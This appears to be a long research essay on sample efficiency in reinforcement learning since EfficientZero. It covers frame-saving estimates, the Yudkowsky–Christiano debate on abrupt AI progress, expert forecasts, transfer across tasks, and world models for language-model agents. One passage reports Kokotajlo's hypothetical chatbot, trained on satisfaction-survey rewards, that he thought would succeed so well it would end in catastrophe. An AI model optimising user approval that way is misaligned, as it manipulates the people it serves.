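| EfficientZero V2 | March 2024 | 1.286 | 1.2 times | 28 |

On an ordinary graph, the line rises by 0.27 from SimPLe to SPR, by 0.68 from SPR to EfficientZero, and then by only 0.20 in more than two years. On a logarithmic graph, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the first two rises have nearly the same slope and the third is almost flat. Measured in ratios, EfficientZero continued a steep rise that was already under way, and the slowdown came afterwards. BBF's median in 2023 was below EfficientZero's, and agents that act without search were still below it in 2025.

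Percentage improvements are also easy to misread. Ye and colleagues describe EfficientZero as 176% better than the previous best in mean score and 163% better in median, which means 2.76 and 2.63 times as high. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, at first took the slightly different percentages in the paper's original version for factors of 1.7 and 1.8.

Even a correctly read ratio is a poor measure of how far ahead an agent is, because scores do not rise in proportion to experience. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' 2021 experiments with MuZero, one tenfold increase in data raised the median score eightfold, and the next raised it by only a third.

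A better measure is how many frames the older agent would need to catch up. It has the same meaning at every score, and we can compare it directly with a doubling time. However, as Shah pointed out, Atari learning curves often level off. If the older agent stops improving below the target, it never catches up and the ratio is infinite.

### How many frames EfficientZero saved

Ye and colleagues did not train MuZero for longer to see when it would catch up. Gwern Branwen estimated the answer from their results. EfficientZero reached about 190% of the human score and their version of MuZero, which uses Reanalyze, about 50%. If MuZero's score kept rising in proportion to its experience, it would need

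190 / 50 = 3.8

times as many frames. Gwern put the budget at 200,000 frames and the answer at 760,000. Atari 100k in fact allows 400,000 frames, which makes the answer about 1.5 million, but the ratio stays the same.

The estimate assumes that MuZero would keep improving at a constant rate well beyond the budget Ye and colleagues set it up for. It also depends on which average we use. Their exact scores give ratios of 1.943 / 0.562 ≈ 3.5 for the mean and 1.090 / 0.227 ≈ 4.8 for the median.

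Scores usually flatten as training continues, so the true ratio is probably higher. Schrittwieser and colleagues' MuZero, which also used Reanalyze, needed 20 million frames, 50 times the Atari 100k budget, to reach a median of 1.27, only slightly above EfficientZero's 1.090. MuZero's median covers all 57 games, including the hard ones that Atari 100k leaves out, so 50 is best taken as a rough upper limit.

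MuZero was not the best data-efficient agent before EfficientZero, however. SPR was, and the same straight-line method gives 2.6 times the frames for SPR by the median and 2.8 by the mean. Sixteen months separate the two papers. With Dorner's Atari doubling times of 10 to 18 months, we would expect a gain of

2^(16/18) ≈ 1.9 to 2^(16/10) ≈ 3.0

EfficientZero falls near the fast end of that range, or above it if SPR's scores would have flattened. Dorner similarly found the result somewhat better than expected for that year, but not extremely far off the trend.

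A longer comparison gives a similar result. On the 26 games, EfficientZero slightly exceeded DQN's median score with 1/500 of the frames, 81 months after DQN appeared in Nature. A factor of 500 is about nine doublings, or one every nine months. Retuning Rainbow gave a tenfold gain without any new idea, so the part of this trend due to better algorithms is slower.

### The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano

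EfficientZero appeared during a long disagreement about how abruptly advanced AI will arrive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expects fairly smooth progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He argues that when a technology is worth a lot of money, many people work on it and find the available improvements early, so large jumps are rare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a whole field can overlook a decisive idea for years, and that a small group may then pull far ahead.

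On November 3, 2021, Yudkowsky told Christiano that the EfficientZero result, if true, looked like a direct refutation of Christiano's view. Yudkowsky considered MuZero to be at the frontier of the work most relevant to general AI. DeepMind had put substantial effort into it, and a few additions had now made it several times more efficient. He also thought the headline percentages were meaningless and asked how many frames the previous best agent would have needed, a question Gwern tried to answer.

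Christiano agreed that frames were the right unit but did not think the jump was remarkable. He said that MuZero's developers had not aimed at tiny amounts of data, and that the previous record belonged to SPR, which came from a much smaller academic group. He guessed that efficiency had improved about fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold with EfficientZero. That rate would not amaze him on a benchmark that only a few people had studied for about two years. He suspected that the latest gain was larger than fourfold, so it might be surprising, but not very surprising.

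He also thought someone could have predicted it. Combining SPR's self-prediction with MuZero's search was an obvious way to use less data by using more computation, and academics had mostly not tried it because MuZero is hard to implement. Ye and colleagues' ablations fit this account, since the loss most similar to SPR's made the largest difference.

Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, wondered why DeepMind had not already tried something so obvious, which people had discussed since about 2018. Christiano agreed that the answer mattered, because if DeepMind had put as much effort into data-efficient Atari as went into the new paper, and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size perhaps a 10–20% chance of big progress. He doubted that DeepMind had tried, because he thought learning Atari in two hours was an uninteresting problem with no economic value. Richard Ngo,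 then a researcher at OpenAI, anticipated the objection that DeepMind believed sample efficiency and games were both on the path to general AI, so if it neglected this problem, people do not always work hard on what leads there.

Yudkowsky replied that if, as Christiano argued, MuZero's weakness with little data lasted two years because few people had worked on it, the last step before dangerous AI might also come from an idea that few people had worked on. He added that if EfficientZero is no evidence against smooth progress, the smooth curves on other benchmarks are hardly evidence for it, since most of those benchmarks were not profitable either.

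Christiano answered that transformative AI would be nothing like Atari. He ranked fields from the fewest to the most people competing in them: data-efficient Atari, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, then language modelling and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far beyond the top of that list, and at least a thousand times less neglected than data-efficient Atari. He conceded that EfficientZero was slight evidence in favour of anyone who expected more variation than he did.

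The main question is whether the decisive work will happen in a crowded field. EfficientZero can't settle it, because Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that this field was nearly empty. The frame estimates support Christiano on the narrower question of size, since a gain of about three times over SPR in 16 months is fast but close to the existing trend. Yudkowsky's point about other benchmarks is also good, but it weakens both sides, because progress on a task that nobody pays for, whether smooth or sudden, is weak evidence about progress on tasks worth billions.

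### Robotics

Christiano said he would have been really surprised if the EfficientZero paper had become a crucial ingredient in making deep reinforcement learning work for robots. Much larger teams with more than $100 million in funding were already working on that problem, and he bet against an outside idea beating them.

Researchers have since adapted EfficientZero's approach to continuous movement. EfficientImitate, a 2022 agent that uses the same kind of search to learn from demonstrations, performed more than four times as well as earlier methods when experience was scarce. Wang and colleagues extended EfficientZero to robot control with EfficientZero V2. Its search uses 32 imagined states to choose a move, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner, so it should be easier to run on a robot in real time.

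But these robots were simulated. Wang and colleagues' example of an agent that learned directly in the real world is Dreamer, in a 2022 experiment by another group. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents MuZero's planning as one framework for learning world models, so the general approach is still part of the field. None of this shows that EfficientZero's particular changes are a crucial ingredient of working robots, and Christiano's forecast looks right so far. That only weakly supports his wider view, because Yudkowsky had not predicted a breakthrough in robotics either.

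### Twenty minutes of Atari

In 2016, five years before EfficientZero, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be capable of a similar feat, outperforming human novices on half of Atari games after only 20 minutes of training play and with no game-specific knowledge. Thirty-three researchers answered, and their combined forecast in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) was a 50% chance within 6.6 years, or by about early 2023. Researchers asked directly when the chance would reach 50% gave an earlier answer of five years, or 2021.

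EfficientZero arrived in that year, but it probably did not meet the milestone, for three reasons:

- Twenty minutes is 18,000 environment steps, less than a fifth of the Atari 100k budget. If EfficientZero's score rose evenly during training, its median after 20 minutes would be about 0.2 and its mean about 0.35.
- Grace and colleagues did not define a novice. People in Tsividis and colleagues' study reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes in three of four games, so novices with the same 20 minutes of practice would set a high bar. People playing their first game would set a much lower one.
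- EfficientZero beat the tester in 14 games after two hours. That is more than half of the 26 games in Atari 100k but only a quarter of the usual 57, and the 26 are among the easier ones.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts only two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by January 2022, and this is not one of them. Scott Alexander's blog post *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) graded the whole list and also marked this one as not yet reached. A strict grader could object that the survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to, so a milestone might count as reached even if no lab had tried it.

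The 2016 respondents were also asked when AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games, with no limit on practice. Their combined answer was 8.8 years, or about 2025, and *Forecasting AI Progress*, which combines the answers differently, gives late 2033. Agent57 reached this milestone in March 2020. Agents therefore succeeded with unlimited data sooner than the experts predicted, but took longer than predicted to succeed with limited data. That is what we would expect if most of the effort went into raising scores.

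The forecast for the 20-minute task also changed little in response to events. When the survey was repeated in 2022, six years after the original, the median date had moved six years later, to 2027, so the task was about five years away both times. Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a moderately hard problem, whatever year it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) still listed the task as one that would imply substantial progress in sample efficiency, and respondents to its 2023 survey gave it at least even odds within ten years. These surveys therefore show what researchers considered difficult, but they are poor evidence about the rate of improvement.

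### 1a3orn's forecasts

1a3orn made more specific predictions at the end of *EfficientZero*, the 2021 explanation of how the agent works:

- Sample efficiency would improve by at least 25% after about six months and at least 100% after about two years, in private if not in public.
- Researchers would try to extend the results to all 57 Atari games, with some success, and to larger video games.
- Within one to four years, interest would shift from single games to learning many tasks efficiently, because returns on Atari would diminish.

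In early 2023, 1a3orn graded the forecasts. The prediction of rapid gains had so far been wrong, since EfficientZero still held the record more than a year later. The predicted shift to many tasks had begun, with systems such as DreamerV3 and DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained on a wide range of tasks. 1a3orn called the broader claim, that large gains were still possible without revolutionary ideas, inevitably subjective but supported by the evidence.

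The two-year window closed in November 2023. By then, BBF had a mean score 16% higher than EfficientZero's, but a lower median. EfficientZero V2 came four months after the deadline, and its published mean and median are 25% and 18% higher than EfficientZero's. The saving in frames could be larger than these gains in score. But to double sample efficiency, EfficientZero V2 would have to match EfficientZero's final scores after 50,000 steps, and such small gains at 100,000 steps make that doubtful. Private results could still prove the forecast right, though nobody outside the labs could check them.

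The other predictions did better. Schwarzer and colleagues extended BBF's tests beyond the 26 games with some success. Researchers applied Dreamer to Minecraft, a much larger game, but its method differs from EfficientZero's. Work on learning many tasks at once has continued, for example in *Mixture-of-World Models*.

The failed prediction matters most for the headroom argument because both assumed that more changes like EfficientZero's would be easy to find, and on this benchmark they were not. Diminishing returns on Atari may explain part of the slowdown, though 1a3orn expected them only after another doubling. Researchers may also have lost interest once an agent had passed the human median. In that case, the slowdown reflects where people chose to work, as the fast gains of 2019 to 2021 partly did, and we can't use either period to measure how much improvement is left.

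## Transfer tests, from single games to open-ended tasks

While scores on Atari 100k levelled off, other researchers worked on agents that learn many tasks. The headroom argument depends on that work because its fourth premise is that gains in sample efficiency carry over to general tasks. This could mean that one algorithm can learn many tasks separately, or that a single, more general agent can keep what it learned on one task and use it on the next. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with one algorithm and nearly fixed settings, but Hafner and colleagues trained a new agent for each task, so the agent that found diamonds in Minecraft can't play Breakout. EfficientZero also starts every game from random weights.

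One way to measure such transfer is

transfer gain = (steps to reach a score from scratch) / (steps to reach it after training on other tasks)

An agent that needs 100,000 steps to learn Pong from scratch, but only 10,000 after learning 25 other games, has a gain of 10. A gain below 1 means the earlier training slowed learning on the new game. Many researchers use a harder test, called *zero-shot*, in which the agent gets no practice on the new task.

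### New levels of familiar games

The smallest step away from the training task is a new level of the same game. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, using MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 games with random levels. Hafner and colleagues also tested DreamerV3 on Procgen. Anand and Walker's team trained an agent on 500 levels of one game for 30 million frames, then tested it on levels it had never played. On their scale, 0 is the lowest possible score in a game and 1 is the highest.

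They also built a model-free control. It uses the same code, network and replay method as MuZero, but learns action values directly and never searches. They then added MuZero's parts back:

| Agent | Average score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Model-free control | 0.36 |
| Control that also learns a model, but doesn't plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs the screen | 0.57 |
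| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own future states | 0.64 |

The contrastive loss trains the agent to tell which later frame really followed the current one. SPR uses the loss in the last row.

Planning is the smallest of the three gains. Learning a model as a training signal adds 0.09, planning with it adds 0.05, and predicting more than rewards and values adds up to 0.14. Predictive signals also mattered more than search on Atari. MuZero still slightly beat the best earlier method, which was designed for new levels and had trained on 200 million frames. With the contrastive loss, MuZero needed only 10 million frames to match the score it reached without it.

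Anand and colleagues found that the extra losses barely helped when they trained on only 10 levels, but helped a lot with 100 or more. They conclude that testing on a single fixed task, as is usual in reinforcement learning, can hide improvements that matter for generalization. If so, Atari 100k may understate the value of some methods.

A developer of PPO and PPG, two competing model-free algorithms, objected in a forum discussion that every agent overfits with 500 levels, so the scores are of little use for judging data efficiency. A member of Anand's team replied with scores from training on unlimited levels. MuZero got 0.68, and 0.93 with screen reconstruction, compared with roughly 0.25 for PPO and 0.52 for PPG, which he had read off a graph in another paper. The objector also found it odd that a value-learning control did so well, since the winners of a public Procgen contest had built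 on PPO and PPG. The team member guessed that larger networks and heavier reuse of data explained it. So the lead over older agents holds up with more levels, but some of it probably comes from replay and network size, as it did on Atari.

### New tasks for the same robot

A new level keeps the goal of the game. In Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, the goal itself changes, for example from picking up an object to pushing it. Anand and colleagues trained agents from camera images on 45 of the tasks, for 50 million steps in all, and tested them on the other five. They then let the agents practise the new tasks for 10 million steps. The figures are success rates:

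| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, no practice | New tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free control | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero that also reconstructs the screen | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

MuZero did much better than the control on tasks it had trained on but failed more than four times out of five on new ones. Reconstructing the screen, which had clearly helped on new Procgen levels, made almost no difference here.

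The results in the last column are less impressive than they look. If the agents divided their practice evenly, they had 2 million steps on each new task, compared with about 1.1 million on each training task. Agents with earlier training failed less often while learning the new tasks than agents that started from scratch, a result Anand and colleagues call "weak positive transfer". MuZero's advantage over the control during this practice was small.

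Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model had seen only situations that came up while the agent pursued the training tasks, and it may have over-represented features that matter for those tasks. The agent could remember only 15 frames. It also had to discover what the new task rewarded, which it couldn't learn from even a good model of how objects move. If that is the main obstacle, better world models alone won't produce fast learning on new tasks. The agent will also need a good way to explore or someone to tell it the goal.

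### One model for 26 games

Two studies from 2026 train a single world model on all the Atari 100k games. *Mixture-of-World Models* extends STORM, an agent that learns in imagination. A STORM model shared across games failed to train when it was given only a label for the current game. Adding several image encoders was not enough either, and the model's imagined frames mixed up one game with another.

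Their agent instead has 12 small transformers, called experts, and a shared one. It picks a few experts for each game, so that games with similar dynamics can use the same ones. Early in training, it also groups the games by how training on each one changes the network's weights, and games in the same group share an image encoder. The agent's mean score is 110.4% of the human reference, compared with 114.2% for 26 separate STORM agents, and it takes up half as much storage as those agents.

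That saves memory but doesn't reduce the experience the agent needs. The single agent played 100,000 steps of each game, as the separate agents did, and got about the same average score. If learning Pong had helped it learn Breakout, we would expect it to score higher. *Mixture-of-World Models* contains no test on a game outside the 26, and the agent always receives a label for the game it is playing.

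Its developers also trained it on all 50 Meta-World tasks, where it succeeded 74.5% of the time after 15 million steps. They compare this with 72.9% for MOORE, a model-free agent that took 100 million steps and received exact object positions instead of images. But their agent had 500 steps to complete a task and MOORE had 150, so the roughly sevenfold difference in training steps may overstate its gain in sample efficiency.

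Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, asks whether larger world models help when data is scarce. Kim first trained an ordinary PPO agent on each game, with hundreds of millions of steps, and then used it to record 100,000 steps. At recorded step i, the agent moved at random with probability

p = 1 − log₁₀(1 + i) / 5

The probability of a random action falls from 1 at the start to 0.4 after 1,000 steps and to 0 at the end, so the expert chose about 91% of the recorded actions. A world model can learn from the early random moves what happens when a player makes mistakes.

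Kim trained a separate transformer on each game's recordings, with 2 to 96 layers and up to 300 million weights. The effect of size on predictions differed by game:

- In 12 games, including Assault and Boxing, larger models always predicted better.
- In six, including Breakout and Alien, the largest models did worse than middling ones, because they memorised the recordings.
- In Pong and Qbert, extra size helped, then hurt, then helped again.
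- In the other six, including Freeway, a small model was already good enough.

Kim trained shared models of up to 1.2 billion weights on all 26 games. Once a model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger no longer worsened its predictions in any game, apparently because the variety of games kept it from memorising any one of them. However, a model trained on a single game still predicted that game better than a shared model of the same size. This is called *negative transfer*, when learning several tasks together makes an agent worse at each.

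Kim then trained new policies entirely inside the best single-game models. In the median game, they recovered 77% of the expert's advantage over random play. Lu and colleagues had found that new policies learn very little inside the frozen models of agents such as STORM and DreamerV3. Kim's models probably did better because their data included the later stages of each game and a range of mistakes, while an agent that learns from scratch records mostly its own weak play. The 100,000 steps are not comparable to the usual Atari 100k budget, because an expert had already done the exploring over hundreds of millions of steps.

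Both studies show that one network can learn many games with little loss in performance, which an agent would need before it could transfer anything, but neither shows that a world model of many games speeds up learning a new one.

### Goals shown as pictures

*A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026), from the robotics company Pantograph, describes Pan, an agent with 4 billion weights that learned mostly from internet video of Minecraft. At test time, a person shows Pan a picture of the desired result, such as a longer stone wall or a wooden floor in a house, and it tries to produce that result. Pantograph did not train it specifically on any of the test goals.

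Video contains neither rewards nor a record of which buttons the player pressed. Pantograph solves the first problem with *hindsight relabeling*, which treats a later frame of a video as the goal of the frames before it. A player who meant to build a house but ended up with a tower has still shown how to build a tower. The model uses these pairs of earlier frames and goals to learn a value function, roughly the probability that the player will later reach the goal frame. Because players differ in skill, the model also has to infer how good each one is from the video. None of this requires the player's actions. The agent then uses a smaller set of recordings that include actions to learn which controls produce the desired changes.

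Pantograph reports that Pan can fight monsters, search for specific objects, cross difficult obstacle courses and build structures on command, including in surroundings unlike any in its training. It argues that developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to pursue goals, and that this limits how far the skill generalizes.

Two differences probably explain most of the contrast between Pan's success with new goals and MuZero's failure on new Meta-World tasks. Pan is shown an image of the goal, while MuZero had to guess what a new task rewarded. Pan also learned from recordings of a very large number of people doing whatever they liked, while MuZero's experience came from 45 tasks. Pan therefore supports the view that broad experience produces transfer, but it is poor evidence about learning from little data, and it can act only in Minecraft. Dreamer 4 also learned from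 recordings of people, but its developers trained it on 20 named tasks.

### Robots and cars

Pantograph wants to apply its method to robots, where varied data is hard to collect. Researchers at Meta have already moved from video to real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model trained first on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model predicts a compressed description of the next scene, and the robot picks the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, although the team had collected no data in either laboratory and had given the model no rewards.

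This is a clearer case of transfer than any of the game results. It also resembles MuZero more than Pan does, because the robot plans with its model. But the 62 hours are only the last part of the model's training, and nobody has compared them with the hours a robot would need without the video.

In *Think2Drive*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2024) applied a method close to Dreamer's to driving. They learned a model of CARLA, a driving simulator, and trained a driving agent inside the model. After three days on one graphics processor, the agent drove at what they call expert level through traffic situations that earlier systems had not handled. It gets the exact positions of other road users from the simulator instead of working them out from cameras. The result extends sample-efficient learning to a more realistic problem, but as with DreamerV3, this was a transfer of the algorithm rather than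 of a trained agent.

### The 18-month forecast

In November 2021, a commenter in the first forum discussion of the EfficientZero paper wrote that the next test was to apply something like EfficientZero to a big problem such as StarCraft, Minecraft or DeepMind's open-ended learning tasks. If someone did so within 18 months and saved as much experience as in Atari, that would be "another blow against long horizons for AGI", meaning that general AI would probably arrive sooner than many people thought. The commenter's reason was that the best StarCraft agents had needed about two centuries of play and still did badly in unusual situations because they had no model of the game.

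The commenter was almost certainly 1a3orn. The commenter mentioned planning a long explainer on how EfficientZero developed, and shortly afterwards 1a3orn published *EfficientZero*, a step-by-step account of the agent.

DreamerV3 appeared in January 2023, within the 18 months that ended that May, and found diamonds in Minecraft, where the model-free agents found none. Because those agents never reached the target, there is no data-saving ratio to compare with Atari. In DMLab's mazes, DreamerV3 used about a tenth of the data that the older agent IMPALA needed. That is a larger gain than EfficientZero's threefold gain over SPR, but IMPALA was not designed to save data.

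So the condition was met if DreamerV3 counts as "something like EfficientZero". Both learn a world model, but DreamerV3 doesn't search and comes from a separate line of work. EfficientZero's own method had spread mainly to simulated robots.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), released the same month by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, presents an agent that explores unfamiliar 3D tasks, forms hypotheses about how they work, and adapts to them about as quickly as people do. It does this by keeping what it finds in memory, without changing its weights. It gained this ability by training on an enormous variety of generated tasks. That made it extremely inefficient by 1a3orn's measure, the experience needed to train an agent from scratch, but it handled new tasks faster than EfficientZero or DreamerV3, which can't use earlier tasks at all.

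The forecast was about timelines, and by May 2023 the argument about timelines had largely moved to language models. GPT-4 was two months old.

### Would a thousand attempts be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, made a more ambitious case in a 2021 exchange with Steven Byrnes. Some people had argued that general AI was decades away because machines need so much more data than humans. Kokotajlo was surprised by EfficientZero and puzzled that those people hardly reacted to it. He then tried to work out what it would mean if the same efficiency held for tasks that matter:

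1. EfficientZero's two hours of play contain about 1,000 stretches of seven seconds. If each counts as one attempt at the game, it learned to play well from about 1,000 attempts.
2. Suppose an important task also takes 1,000 attempts, and each attempt lasts 20,000 hours, twice the 10,000 hours that a person might spend on mastering something. The total is 20 million hours, or ten million times what EfficientZero had. (Kokotajlo wrote 10 million hours, but his ratio is right.)
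3. EfficientZero trained for about a day on hardware worth $10,000. If a developer in 2030 spent $10 billion on hardware that was 100 times cheaper, and ran it for 100 days, the available computation would grow by a factor of

   1,000,000 × 100 × 100 = 10,000,000,000

4. The extra experience uses up a factor of ten million, which leaves a factor of 1,000 for a larger network.

Kokotajlo pointed out that the argument needs to hold for only one task, if that task is dangerous or world-changing. He was arguing against the view that AI would do short tasks by about 2030 but long ones only in the 2040s, because long tasks need so much more training.

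The argument's weak step is assuming that 1,000 attempts are enough regardless of how long each one lasts. A seven-second stretch of Atari contains about 105 steps, and the agent often scores in that time. At the same rate, an attempt lasting 20,000 hours contains more than a billion steps, and the agent has to learn which of them led to success. Even within Atari, EfficientZero did badly at Private Eye, where rewards are far apart.

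DreamerV3's Minecraft runs offer a rough test, in which a thousand attempts were not enough for the agent to learn even a half-hour task. A thousand full episodes come to 36 million steps, and most of the 2023 runs had not found a diamond by then. Even after 100 million steps, the improved version of the agent rarely found one.

Byrnes objected to how EfficientZero plans. He thought it scored well on data efficiency without gaining the ability that makes data efficiency interesting, though he admitted that this sounded like moving the goalposts. EfficientZero plans one time step at a time, which he considers a brute-force method that won't scale to the real world. The brain can plan at several levels of detail and create new levels as it goes. A person who decides to buy cucumbers at the shop, for example, has made a plan that covers millions of muscle movements. In his view, EfficientZero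 still does the brute-force work, but does it inside its model, where it no longer counts as data.

He then asked how such a system could learn to write good research posts. Plenty of finished posts exist, but the thinking that produced them happens in people's heads. A network trained on the posts might learn only their conclusions, and he took GPT-3 as some evidence that it would. Recording the writers' brain activity would not help much either, because scans are too coarse and noisy. He accepted that something like EfficientZero might learn to query a slow molecular simulation, build a faster model of it, and use that to design a molecule, but he classed this as narrow AI.

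Kokotajlo replied with the example of a chatbot. A developer would pretrain it on logs of human conversations, then train it with the EfficientZero algorithm, using a vastly larger network, while it talked to hundreds of thousands of people for several years. It would be rewarded for high marks in a satisfaction survey after months of contact. Kokotajlo thought this would work so well that it would end in catastrophe.

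Developers went on to use part of that recipe, pretraining chatbots on human text and then improving them by reinforcement learning from people's ratings, but they left out a learned model of the user and EfficientZero's search. They also solved part of Byrnes's problem. A language model can write out its reasoning on a problem with a checkable answer, and a program can reward the attempts that succeed, so this training needs no record of human thought. Byrnes was right that EfficientZero's way of planning would not spread, but wrong to expect that networks trained on finished text could only repeat other people's conclusions.

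### Fast learning in language models

In a later discussion of EfficientZero, one of SPR's developers predicted that reinforcement learning agents would increasingly start from a general-purpose pretrained model instead of from scratch, and would need only a little training on the task itself. Other participants wondered about using a language model as the world model and tree search to plan what to write. One of them estimated that EfficientZero simulates about a million steps for each real one. At GPT-3's price of 8 cents per thousand tokens, simulating a million tokens for each one written would cost $80 per token written. EfficientZero's published settings imply 15,000 simulated steps per real step, which would still cost $1.20 per token written.

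Gwern Branwen thought language models already used a low-compute form of planning by writing 20 or 100 answers and keeping the best. He expected deeper search to bring diminishing returns. He also noted that a search for the most probable text tends to get stuck repeating the same phrase.

ARC-AGI-3 allows a more direct comparison between pretrained models and learners that start from scratch. The benchmark consists of small interactive games with unstated rules and goals, so a player has to experiment to learn what its actions do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) scores players by how many actions they need compared with people, so the test measures sample efficiency on new games. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved half the games.

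When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The 30-point difference for the same model shows how much scores depend on the surrounding software, which determines, for example, what the model can keep in view between moves.

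These models learn a new game in far fewer actions than an Atari agent needs because they have already trained on large amounts of text and then, through reinforcement learning, on many kinds of task. By Dwarkesh Patel's estimates, a frontier model trains on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a person encounters before adulthood. How quickly people learn an unfamiliar video game also depends on what they know before they start.

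The test is close to the fair comparison that human learning studies call for, in which an agent first gets broad experience and then a short time with something unfamiliar. EfficientZero learns from little data but can't reuse what it learns, while the language models can reuse what they learn but need an enormous amount of data first. The scores don't separate how much of the rise between March and November came from better algorithms, more computation, or practice on similar games, so they are weak evidence about headroom with data and hardware held fixed. They are stronger evidence about transfer, because models with broad pretraining made the large gains on unfamiliar tasks, not agents that learned each task from scratch with little data.

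### Language-model agents in simulated worlds

World models have since returned as a tool for training language-model agents. Agents that use websites or office software learn by trial and error, but real steps are slow and sometimes risky. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train such agents on simulated steps. A language model receives the current page and the agent's action, reasons about what should happen, and writes the next page and a reward. It draws on a growing store of real recordings and invents new tasks that are slightly too hard for the current agent.

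On WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, an agent trained only on simulated steps beat every rival method by more than 30% in success rate. In two simpler environments, an online shop and a text-based household game, agents trained this way performed better in the end than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and needed less real experience. The training method is the same as Dreamer's, except that it uses text instead of compressed images.

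In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) went further, with a simulator that had no data from the environments where they tested the agents. It relied on what a language model had already learned about how such software behaves. Open models they trained with it outscored GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, on a test of customer-service conversations.

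SimPLe and Dreamer had to learn how each game works from the agent's own play. Here most of the world model's knowledge comes from text that people wrote about websites, shops and software, and the agent's own experience only corrects it. The same is true of the coding agent that Zhang, Cui and colleagues described in November 2026, which wrote game-playing programs from an environment's source code. Saving real steps is useful because they are the slow and expensive part, but only some of the saving in these experiments comes from a better method for learning a model from little data. The simulators are also likely to be least reliable where little has been written, such as in a company's private software or a game with invented rules. An agent there would again have to learn how things work from its own experience.
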